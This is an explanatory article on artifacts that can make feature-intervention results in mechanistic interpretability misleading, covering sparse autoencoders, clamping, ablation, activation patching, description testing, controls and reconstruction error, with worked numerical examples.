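# Artifacts that make feature intervention results misleading

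## Feature descriptions and the interventions used to test them

A feature intervention is an experiment that tests a description of one feature inside a trained neural network, such as "this stands for mentions of a bridge". The researcher changes the feature while the network runs and compares the output with what the description predicts. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field in which researchers explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. The edit itself can create misleading results, called artifacts, by producing the expected output for the wrong reason or by hiding a real effect.

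### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. These outputs come from attention heads, which carry information between positions, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. The numbers at any intermediate point are called activations.

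A single coordinate of the residual stream rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers usually work from the hypothesis that properties of the text correspond to directions in activation space, and that a network can fit many more directions than it has dimensions by making them almost perpendicular. A feature here is a direction proposed to represent one property.

To find candidate directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. Written out with the leftover included, the decomposition of an activation x is

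$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + e(x)$$

Here b is a constant vector, f_i(x) is the activation of feature i (how strongly it is present), d_i is its decoder direction, scaled to length one, and e(x) is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the SAE does not reconstruct. The SAE computes each f_i(x) by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adding a constant and replacing any negative result with zero. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large feature activations, so most features are at zero most of the time. In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The error therefore accounted for up to 35% of the variance, enough that keeping or discarding it can change the result of an intervention.

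### What a description claims, and who writes it

One of those 34 million features is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge itself, in several languages and in photographs, although they trained the SAE only on text. Weaker activations occur on similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions. "Mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge" is therefore a fair summary of the strong activations but a less accurate description of the weaker ones.

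So far the description covers only inputs. It can also make a claim about outputs, for example that turning the feature up will make the model produce text about the bridge. The inputs that activate a feature can differ in topic from the outputs it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but pushes the output towards war when amplified. Together, these suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who had read only the activating sentences would have described the feature as "business competition" and wrongly predicted that amplifying it would produce more text about business.

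The simplest way to describe a feature is for a person to read the texts on which it is most active. Nobody can do this for millions of features, so a second language model commonly reads a sample of activating texts and writes a sentence about what they share. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that these descriptions generally capture a feature's effect on the output less well than descriptions written from the tokens the feature promotes.

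A newer approach has a model describe its own features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to take a feature's direction in place of an input token and describe which inputs activate the feature. They tested it on 1,550 features held back from training, and another model graded how closely each description matched a reference label. The fine-tuned Llama scored 76 out of 100. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to describe the same Llama features, scored 70, and copying the label of the most similar training feature scored 58.5. The advantage of self-description looks real but modest. The reference labels cover only what activates a feature, so even a perfect score would not show that a description captures how the feature affects the model's output.

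Related tools also produce fluent answers that still need to be verified. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that answer free-form questions about vectors inserted into their prompt, including SAE features. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to explain features from their decoder directions, and lists as a limitation that agreement with reference explanations does not establish correctness. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a model to describe its whole activations in words, rather than single features. The explanations sometimes included plainly false details about the input, though they usually had the right theme. In one test, the explanation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was going to use "rabbit" as the rhyme in a couplet. The researchers rewrote the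 explanation to be about a mouse, converted the difference between the two versions into a direction, and added that direction to the activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

Whoever writes it, then, a description is a hypothesis.

### Why researchers intervene

Activating examples show that a feature and a property occur together, but not whether anything later in the network uses the feature. Templeton and colleagues note of their own examples that a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function.

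The same problem arises with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property off the activations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example from vision transformers, which process image patches as tokens, on an object-counting task. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count from the object tokens. Probe accuracy can therefore overstate or understate a representation's causal role.

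Drawing on several earlier evaluations, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that neither accurate reconstruction nor interpretability guarantees that an SAE feature has causal value or is useful for a task, so researchers have to change a feature to find out what depends on it.

### Three ways to change a feature

Clamping fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value c during the forward pass (the computation that takes an input to an output). If the experimenter leaves the reconstruction error in place, as Templeton and colleagues did, the whole edit amounts to adding one vector:

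$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

On a prompt that has nothing to do with bridges, f_i(x) is zero, so clamping the feature to c adds c times its decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues set c for the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times the highest activation they had observed in the SAE's training data, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering by addition, which *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) writes as h ← h + αd_f, is similar but adds a fixed amount α of the direction regardless of how active the feature already is. With c and α both set to 10, the two edits match if the feature starts at zero, but if it starts at 3, clamping adds 7 units of the direction and steering adds 10.

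Ablation removes the feature's contribution:

$$x' = x - (f_i(x) - a)\,d_i$$

Setting a = 0 is the same as clamping the feature at zero. Some researchers instead set a to the feature's average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. They can also ablate an entire component, such as an attention head, by replacing its output in the same way.

Researchers usually measure an intervention's effect by the change in the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer token minus the logit of another. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence to complete with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and compared "Sacramento" with "Albany". They ablated each active feature in turn and recorded the change in the logit difference. The five features with the largest effects concerned Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles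 Lakers. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation strength on that prompt, and the California feature 97th. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of ablating it was 0.12. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and two prompts are a small sample, but the results show that activation strength can be a poor guide to causal effect.

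Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with an activation from another run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. Researchers run the model on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store an activation. They then run it on a base prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with the stored activation in place of the model's own. If the model now answers "Paris", the patched site matters for recalling where a landmark is. Copying the entire state at a site, as in this example, is called whole-state patching.

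A state carries much more than one feature, so subspace patching copies only the part along chosen directions. For a single direction v of length one, the edit is

$$x'_{\text{base}} = x_{\text{base}} + (v\cdot x_{\text{source}} - v\cdot x_{\text{base}})\,v$$

The projection v · x is how far the activation x extends in the direction v. If the source has a projection of 8 and the base has 2, the edit adds 6v to the base. The base then has the source's value along v and keeps its own value in every direction perpendicular to v.

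Patching along a feature's decoder direction v generally differs from clamping the feature at its value in the source run. Clamping uses the activation that the SAE computes, which includes a bias and a cut-off at zero. Patching uses the projection onto v, which has no cut-off. Because the dictionary's directions are not exactly perpendicular, the projection also includes a small contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with v. Two experimenters who say that they "set the bridge feature to its value on the other prompt" may therefore have made different edits.

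### Information, control and ordinary use

A successful intervention can lead researchers to conclude more than the experiment supports. Three claims should be kept separate: that the feature carries information about a property, that setting the feature can control the output, and that the model normally uses the feature as described.

A property can be readable from a model's activations without being controllable through them. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tests Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, on choices about risk after an earlier gain or loss. A direction at layer 18 indicated whether that earlier outcome was already settled or still only on paper, including on prompts not used to find the direction. Moving the activation along this direction did not reliably change the risks that the model chose. The result may be specific to Gemma, to this property or to tasks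 with numerical answers, a limitation stated in the paper, but it is enough to rule out a general inference from readable to controllable.

Steering a feature can control a model's output even if the model doesn't ordinarily use the feature that way. This problem is harder to detect, because the experiment appears to succeed. Setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its recorded maximum, on a prompt where it would normally be inactive, shows that the model *can* respond to the feature in a way that fits the description. Templeton and colleagues took the success of such steering as compelling evidence that their descriptions matched how the model uses the features. The steering results alone don't fully support that conclusion, because no ordinary input puts the model in that condition. Their ablations are much better evidence of a role in ordinary computation, because they test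 features at the values they take by themselves and on closely related prompts. Ablating the California feature affected the output when the answer was a state capital, as its description implies it should, but had little effect when the prompt instead asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team.

An intervention can show that a feature matters without showing what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these as causal relevance and causal role in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, and cite a cautionary example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, while permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden change also disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect overstates the region's own contribution. Intervening on a feature in a neural network likewise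 measures the combined effect of the feature and everything that reacts to the edit.

Some philosophers set further conditions for saying that a network represents a property. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes Harding's account, which requires that the activations carry information about the property, that the network use this information, and that the network be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests the first condition. Experimenters test the second by erasing the information and checking whether performance falls. They test the third by moving the activations towards what a probe reads as the correct value and checking whether the network's answers improve.

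### Two ways for a test to mislead

A test gives a false confirmation when a wrong description passes it, and a false refutation when a correct description fails it. The same result can correctly confirm one claim and falsely confirm another. For example, if a model talks about bridges when a feature is clamped to an extreme value, this confirms that the feature can make the model talk about bridges. But if the model never relied on the feature when reading about bridges, the same result would falsely confirm that it ordinarily does.

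Four artifacts cause many of the misleading results. An intervention can push activations to values, or combinations of values, outside the range they take on ordinary inputs. This can provoke responses that the model never shows in normal operation, or degrade the output so much that a real effect is hidden. Self-repair, in which later components offset part of an ablation, can make a feature the model uses appear unused. Discarding the reconstruction error changes the output by itself, and that change can be mistaken for the feature's effect. Keeping the error may preserve a second trace of the property, which masks the feature's removal. In a patching illusion, which Makelov and colleagues demonstrated, the copied direction changes the output through a pathway that ordinary inputs leave unused, so the model behaves as if the experimenter had changed the feature even though the patch bypassed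 it.

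## Stating what the description predicts, and the controls

The feature description "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge" is too vague to fail a test. If text about San Francisco activates the feature, or if amplifying it produces text about fog, a sympathetic reader can count either as a success. Before running the experiment, the researcher has to write down which texts should activate the feature, which outputs should change and how, how she will score them, and what score would count against the description.

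The scoring rule matters as much as the prediction. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) had the language model Gemma 2B describe its own features, then took 100 cases in which its description disagreed with a label written by GPT-3.5. Grading leniently by hand, they judged only the self-description correct in 33 cases and only the GPT-3.5 label correct in 9. Under a stricter rule, the counts were 20 and 21. Someone who chose the rule after seeing the texts could have reported either a clear win for the self-descriptions or a near tie.

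### Claims about inputs and claims about outputs

An input claim is about what activates the feature, and an output claim is about what it promotes. For the feature that activates on business competition but pushes the output towards war, the correct input claim is that sentences about competing firms activate it more than other sentences do. The correct output claim is that amplifying it makes the model write more about war.

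Claims about when a feature activates and claims about what it does when amplified concern different parts of the network, so one can be true while the other is false. A feature's activation on a text depends on the earlier layers and the SAE's encoder. Its effect depends on its decoder direction and the later layers. A researcher who has described a feature only as "active on text about business competition" has predicted nothing about steering, and the description can still be correct if amplifying the feature produces text about war or nothing recognisable. The failed steering test is evidence only against the further assumption that features promote whatever they activate on.

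That assumption often fails. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two descriptions for each of 100 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, one based on activating texts (the input description) and one based on the tokens that the feature's direction promotes (the output description). They used only descriptions that had passed tests of both kinds. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input description. For another 23%, the two covered different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

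Input tests can fail because of flaws in the test itself, such as a poor choice of texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built new prompts for 1,850 features that were labelled "dead" because no text in a reference dataset had activated them. They made the prompts from the tokens those features promote. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers.

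### Testing both claims about one feature

In the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads only a feature's description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones that should not. The researchers run all ten through the model under study and record the feature's highest activation in each sentence. The description passes if the average for the activating sentences exceeds the average for the neutral ones. It fails if the feature stays at zero on all ten sentences, so the pass rate can be far below 50%.

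For the output test, they clamp the feature at every token position while the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". Each prompt runs at two positive and two negative clamping values, which gives twelve short texts. They repeat this with two other features chosen at random. To make the comparison fair, they choose clamping values that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same average amount for every feature. A judge, GPT-4o mini, then reads the description and the three sets of texts and picks the set that fits best. The description passes if the judge picks the set from the feature it describes, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

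In their main comparison, descriptions from activating texts did better on the input test and descriptions from promoted tokens did better on the output test, in some cases by 15 to 30 points. Their additional results are less clear-cut. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed for SAE features in the MLP layers of two models, with an uncertainty of up to about ±3 points.

| Source of the description | Llama-3.1 8B, input | Llama-3.1 8B, output | GPT-2 small, input | GPT-2 small, output |
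| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activating texts | 56.4 | 49.6 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| Tokens the direction favours | 20.2 | 48.2 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| Tokens that change under amplification | 25.4 | 53.1 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| All three descriptions joined | 39.1 | 55.5 | 24.4 | 37.2 |

For GPT-2 small, descriptions from activating texts passed the output test about as often as guessing would, although 40% of them passed the input test. For Llama, the output scores of the three single methods are too close to rank with confidence. The large, consistent difference in these columns is in the input scores, which are low for descriptions written from promoted tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output test fairly noisy, so one feature's result is much weaker evidence than a pass rate over hundreds of features.

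### Scoring how a description fails

A pass or fail result doesn't show what is wrong with a description. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) instead uses four scores between 0 and 1, three for inputs and one for outputs.

Clarity measures whether someone could use the description to produce activating text. A language model writes texts that express the described concept, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on them with its activations on texts sampled randomly from a large dataset. They don't ask the model for texts that lack the concept, because naming a concept can influence what the model writes even when it is told to leave the concept out. If A is the probability that a random concept text activates the feature more than a random dataset text, clarity is |2A − 1|. A score of 0 means the activations don't separate the two groups, and 1 means they separate them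 completely.

Responsiveness uses the same formula on existing text. The evaluating model rates natural samples, taken from both high and low activation levels, as not expressing the concept, partly expressing it or clearly expressing it. The researchers drop the middle group and compare the other two. Purity uses the same rated samples but measures how often the strongly activating ones contain the concept, by averaging precision over all activation thresholds. A feature that responds to two unrelated topics, but whose description mentions only one, can have good responsiveness and poor purity.

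One example is a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", which the description reduced to "belt". The natural texts that activated the feature contained the word, so responsiveness and purity were high. Sentences written from the description were about ordinary belts and didn't activate the feature, so clarity was low.

The fourth score, faithfulness, tests the output claim. The researchers let the model continue random texts with the feature set to several different strengths, and the evaluating model rates whether the concept appears. With R₀ as the share of continuations containing the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max as the highest share at any strength,

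$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If the concept almost never appears without the intervention, a faithfulness of 0.2 means that it appeared in about a fifth of the continuations at the most favourable strength.

Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 randomly chosen features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Their best descriptions from activating texts averaged 0.57 for clarity, 0.78 for responsiveness and 0.69 for purity, but only 0.21 for faithfulness. Descriptions from favoured tokens had the highest faithfulness, at 0.29, and the lowest clarity, at 0.38. Having a stronger language model write the descriptions improved the input scores much more than faithfulness. In a separate comparison, replacing Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o raised clarity from 0.50 to 0.61 but left faithfulness at 0.17. For individual neurons in the same Gemma model, faithfulness was about 0.01.

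A correct description can still get a low faithfulness score. Puri and colleagues point out that the score works poorly for features that suppress a concept, since a rare concept has little room to become rarer. Their procedure also doesn't check whether the steered text is grammatical or meaningful. The score can also be too high. It takes the best result from several steering strengths and never goes below zero, so when a concept is common in ordinary text, chance variation alone can give an inert feature a positive score. Scoring the same continuations against the descriptions of other features would show how large that chance score is.

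### What a failed steering test is worth

Some features have high input scores but low output scores, which raises the question of how closely the two are linked. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity (how many features are active at once), and scored each SAE for interpretability and steering. For interpretability, a language model wrote descriptions of features from examples, then used the descriptions to predict which unseen texts would activate those features. For steering, a judge rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these three ratings, which is close to zero if any one of them is.

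The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores were weakly associated (Kendall's tau = 0.298, 95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a random pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The association was strongest in the sparsest SAEs (tau = 0.54) and not distinguishable from zero in the least sparse ones.

Wang and colleagues also selected the features that most change the model's next-token probabilities, which at least roughly doubled the steering scores. An SAE's interpretability had no detectable correlation with its gain from this selection (tau −0.07). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the most effective steering features. The result doesn't fully support that conclusion, because they measured gain as each SAE's percentage improvement over its own starting score,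 and an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain.

All these correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't measure how likely one well-described feature is to steer. But evidence about single features is consistent with them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, distinguish features whose activating texts match the tokens their direction favours from features whose effect on generated text matches those tokens. The second kind steered significantly better, while the first was relatively ineffective even when it looked relevant to the concept. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, features chosen by experts scored 98.9 out of 100 for separating texts with the target concept from other texts, but only 57.8 for steering. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite an earlier result from *Automatically Interpreting Millions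 of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), in which several input-based scores were negatively correlated with a score based on intervention.

Features with good input descriptions often fail steering tests, so a failure is weak evidence against such a description. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of features with a correct input description fail a steering test, as do 90% of those with a wrong one. If the description had a 50% chance of being correct before the test, a failure lowers that chance only to 44%. A failure is much stronger evidence against an output description. If only 20% of features with a correct output description fail, and 90% of those with a wrong one do, the probability drops from 50% to 18%.

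Even a correct output description can fail the test if the researcher chose the wrong strength or the SAE's dictionary lacks a single feature for the property. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the common practice of picking the features whose activations are most strongly associated with a behaviour doesn't select the best ones for steering. Features whose directions were close to a probe's direction for the behaviour steered about equally well, which fits the idea that an SAE can split one property across several features. Amplifying only one of them may then have too little effect to detect.

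### Controls and what they exclude

When steering succeeds, the researcher still has to rule out other explanations. The simplest control is to run the same model on the same prompt without the edit, which shows how often the expected text appears anyway. Each of the other controls replaces one part of the experiment.

| Control | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random direction of equal length | Any push of this size would have the effect | Any direction that later layers respond to would have it |
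| Another feature at equal strength | Amplifying any learned feature would have the effect | The judge prefers the target's text whatever the description is |
| Shuffled description | The judge would accept the text for almost any description | A closely related description would do equally well |
| Unrelated prompts | The prompt supplied the theme | The effect appears only in some contexts |
| Blinded judge | Knowing which text is the steered one influenced the rating | The text reveals its origin, for example by being garbled |

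*SAEScientist-Bench* combines several of these controls. For each prompt, the model writes one text without an edit, one with the feature's direction added and one with a random direction of the same length added. A GPT-4o judge rates how strongly each text expresses the target concept, from 0 to 4, without knowing which is which. The steering score is the feature's rating minus the higher of the two control ratings, with negative results set to zero, multiplied by 25 to give a scale from 0 to 100. If the steered text averages 3 and the controls average 0.5 and 1, the score is 50. Subtracting the higher control rating keeps a feature from getting credit for an effect that any disturbance would produce.

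A random direction is a weak control, though. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, its overlap with any particular direction is typically about 0.016, where 1 means they coincide. Adding a random vector therefore causes little change along whichever direction the later layers read. A second feature from the same SAE is a stronger control, because the SAE learned its direction from the model's own activations. The researcher also has to decide what "equal strength" means. Two added vectors of the same length can change the output by very different amounts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues matched the change in next-token probabilities instead.

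Unrelated prompts also need to be chosen carefully. A prompt about a diplomatic crisis could produce talk of war without any intervention, and an open-ended prompt like "I think" avoids that problem. But if the description is "promotes war vocabulary in text about business", an open-ended prompt may never lead to business, and the feature would then fail a test of something its description doesn't predict. The researcher needs business prompts that rarely lead to talk of war without the intervention, and non-business prompts to test whether the effect depends on the context as the description implies.

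Input tests have an equivalent control, which *SAEScientist-Bench* calls hard negatives. For a feature described as "text in Portuguese", these include English text about the Portuguese language. A feature for the topic of Portuguese would also be active on this English text, so the comparison distinguishes it from a feature for the language itself. Randomly chosen neutral text would seldom distinguish the two.

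### A high hit rate that disappears

Suppose a researcher browses an SAE and picks 100 features whose steered texts look striking (all numbers here are invented). She then runs a three-way test like that of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, comparing each feature with two others drawn at random from the whole dictionary. The judge picks the right texts for 72 of the 100 descriptions, compared with about 33 expected from guessing.

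She then shuffles the descriptions among the hundred features, so that the texts from a cooking feature, for example, now come with the description "legal disputes". The texts and the judge stay the same. The judge still picks the target feature's texts in 70 cases. Each rate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the difference of 2 points is well within chance, and the correct descriptions had no detectable effect on the result.

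The cause is how she picked the features. Her 100 features had vivid themes, while most features drawn at random produced text with no clear theme. When asked to choose the set that best fit a description, the judge chose whichever set had a noticeable theme. The guessing rate of one third applies only when the target's texts have no advantage apart from the description, so it doesn't apply here. Gur-Arieh and colleagues met that condition on average because they drew both the target and comparison features at random.

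She can fix the test by drawing the comparison features from the same 100. Suppose the judge now picks the right texts for 58 of the correct descriptions and 34 of the shuffled ones. The 24-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it measures what the descriptions contribute better than the 58 alone. She should also check which descriptions she swapped. If all 100 features concern cooking, "baking" may be paired with texts about roasting, and the judge may accept it. A high score for shuffled descriptions would then mean that the descriptions capture the general topic but not the differences between features.

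### When a model describes or judges itself

Self-descriptions complicate the controls, because the same model can be the object of the experiment, the source of the description and the judge of the result. Kharlapenko and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced the activation at "X" with a feature's decoder direction multiplied by a chosen scale. The model's explanations were contradictory at low scales and vague at high scales. One feature was active on words that start with "Char", but the model's explanations for it included giving (apparently from "charity") and being charming. A reader could not have worked out the real pattern from these explanations.

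They scored the descriptions by hand and by agreement with the GPT-3.5 labels, which was 51% to 54%. Neither method tests what the feature does to the output on ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues also didn't score their feature descriptions by steering. They compared them with reference labels and used a simulator, a model that predicts from a description how strongly the feature will activate on each token. Llama's descriptions of its own features gave a correlation of 0.45 between predicted and real activations, slightly above the 0.43 for the reference labels. Both the simulator and the describing model had learned from labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, so they may share some of those labels' patterns and errors.

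In a separate task, Li and colleagues used real interventions as the standard. They copied an activation from a run on "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They then trained a model on such cases to predict the outcome from the copied activation. Qwen3-8B predicted the results of interventions on itself exactly in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B trained to predict the same Qwen results, and 5.0% for Qwen without this training. This scoring isn't circular, because the actual run determines the correct answer. But it doesn't validate feature descriptions, because the copied activation contains everything at that position. A model could sometimes succeed by detecting "Rome" in it and answering "Italy", without having learned how its own layers use the information.

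Among later methods, the rhyme experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes closer to testing a description by intervention, because they derived the edit from the explanation's wording and scored it by the model's actual output.

Self-explanation of the kind Kharlapenko and colleagues used is a form of steering, since the experimenter inserts a direction and reads what the model writes. If the direction makes words about war more likely, the explanation may mention war for that reason alone. Steering the same model with the same direction would then produce war text, and the description would pass. This second experiment mostly repeats the first, and doesn't show that text about war activates the feature or that the model uses the feature this way on ordinary inputs. Descriptions based on the tokens that change under amplification have much the same problem when scored by steering.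 An input test on new texts provides more independent evidence.

Leaving the edit on while the model judges the result is worse. An amplified war feature may lead the model to mention war in its verdict whatever text it reads. The judge should therefore be an unedited model, preferably from another family, and its prompt should not reveal which texts come from the intervention.

Circularity can also arise without any self-description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used GPT-4o mini both to write descriptions and to judge the steered texts, so the judge might favour associations that only the same model would make. To check this, they had three graduate students make the same three-way choice for 100 features, and a statistical test supported using the model in place of human judges. Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's ratings with the larger GPT-4o's. The ratings matched for 93% of the texts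 that GPT-4o had rated as lacking the concept, 79% of those it had rated as clearly expressing it, and only 45% of those in between. Subtle steering effects are likely to fall in that middle group, where a sample of human ratings is most useful.

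## Editing an activation through an imperfect sparse autoencoder

After settling on the prediction and the controls, the researcher has to write her edit into the running model. She can replace the activation with the edited SAE reconstruction alone, or she can add the reconstruction error back before passing the result on. These two methods send different vectors to the later layers, even with the same feature, prompt and clamped value.

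### Replacing the activation or keeping the error

Write z for the feature's activation on the current token, c for the clamped value and d for the decoder direction, and split the activation x into its reconstruction x̂ and the error e. Changing the feature from z to c adds (c − z)d to the reconstruction, because every other term in the sum stays the same. If the edited reconstruction replaces the activation, the later layers receive

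$$x'_{\text{replaced}} = \hat{x} + (c - z)\,d = x + (c - z)\,d - e$$

If the researcher adds the error back, e cancels and leaves the clamping formula introduced earlier:

$$x'_{\text{kept}} = \hat{x} + (c - z)\,d + e = x + (c - z)\,d$$

The last expression no longer contains the constant or any of the other features, so she needs only z and d to make the edit. The two results differ by e for every value of c, including c = z, which leaves the feature unchanged.

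For example, suppose an activation has three coordinates and the SAE has two active features and no constant. Feature 1 has direction (1, 0, 0) and activation 4, and feature 2 has direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and activation 5. The reconstruction is (4, 3, 4), but the real activation is (5, 3, 3), so the error is (1, 0, −1). The model's logit difference is the first coordinate minus the third.

| What the later layers receive | Activation | Logit difference |
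| --- | --- | --- |
| Original activation | (5, 3, 3) | 2 |
| Reconstruction, no edit | (4, 3, 4) | 0 |
| Reconstruction, feature 1 at zero | (0, 3, 4) | −4 |
| Feature 1 at zero, error kept | (1, 3, 3) | −2 |

Someone who compares the edited reconstruction with the original model finds a drop of 6 and attributes all of it to feature 1, but reconstruction damage accounts for 2 of the 6. Comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one gives a drop of 4, the same as the edit that keeps the error.

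The two methods agree here only because the logit difference is a linear function of the activation, but later layers contain thresholds. Suppose a later unit outputs the first coordinate minus 4, or zero if that is negative. It outputs 1 on the original activation and 0 on the reconstruction. Ablating feature 1 in the reconstruction leaves the output at 0, so comparing the two SAE runs shows no effect. If we keep the error, ablating feature 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Using the unedited reconstruction as the baseline removes the reconstruction damage from the comparison, but the experiment still measures the feature's role in a damaged model.

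The formula is also correct only if z and d are in the model's own units. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) trains SAEs on activations after subtracting their mean and dividing by a scale α, so an ablation must subtract αzd. Leaving out α gives an edit of the wrong size that otherwise looks correct.

Running the SAE again on the edited activation is a poor way to confirm the edit, because the encoder measures a feature along its own direction w, which usually differs from the decoder direction d. If w · d is 0.8 and the feature started at 4, subtracting 4d lowers the measured value by only 3.2. The SAE therefore still computes a value of 0.8 for a feature that the researcher has removed.

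### What survives an ablation

After the ablation that keeps the error, the example activation still has 1 of its original 5 units along feature 1's direction. If the feature represents bridges, the later layers still receive a weak bridge signal. If that is enough for them, the output may not change, and a correct description of the feature will look wrong. If the SAE instead overestimates a feature by 1 unit, the error contains −1 unit of the feature's direction, and an ablation that keeps the error leaves the activation at −1 along that direction instead of zero.

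*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a property can end up entirely in the error. Three properties with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 share a two-dimensional activation, with directions 120 degrees apart. Their contributions largely cancel, leaving the activation (0.17, 0.30). The optimal SAE in the paper's analysis gives the first feature an activation of 0.3 and the other two zero, so it reconstructs (0, 0.30). The remaining error, (0.17, 0), comes entirely from the difference in strength between the second and third properties. Ablating the second feature does nothing because it is already zero, even though the second property is present at 0.5. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction removes the only trace of the difference between the second and third properties.

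In another of their examples, an ablation misleads even though the reconstruction is perfect. Two properties with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 have opposite directions, so the activation contains only their difference, 0.2. The SAE assigns 0.2 to one feature and zero to the other, and ablating the active feature moves the activation to zero. Removing the stronger property would have moved it to −0.8. Cui and colleagues prove that SAEs recover the true features exactly when those features are extremely sparse, so that hardly any two are active together. Their analysis leaves out biases and the usual sparsity penalty, and it assumes an encoder that mirrors the decoder. It shows that these failures are possible, but not how common they are in language models.

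Ablating a feature can also leave the property it represents intact in other features. A large dictionary may split one property into several narrower features, such as separate ones for suspension bridges and railway bridges, and ablating one of them leaves the rest. In absorption, a general feature is inactive on some inputs because a narrower feature already includes its direction. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might be active on most such words but not on "snake", because the direction of the snake feature already contains the first-letter information. Ablating the S feature on "snake" then changes nothing, which looks like evidence that the model doesn't use the first letter. Ablating the snake feature would damage the model's spelling, which would be unexpected if the feature had been described only as representing the animal.

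### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the SAE error is systematic. Keeping it is therefore riskier than keeping random noise, which would carry little risk. For public SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the error vector from the original activation. They used 150,000 activations to fit it and another 97,000 to test it. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A second regression, which predicts the squared length of the error, explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in that length.

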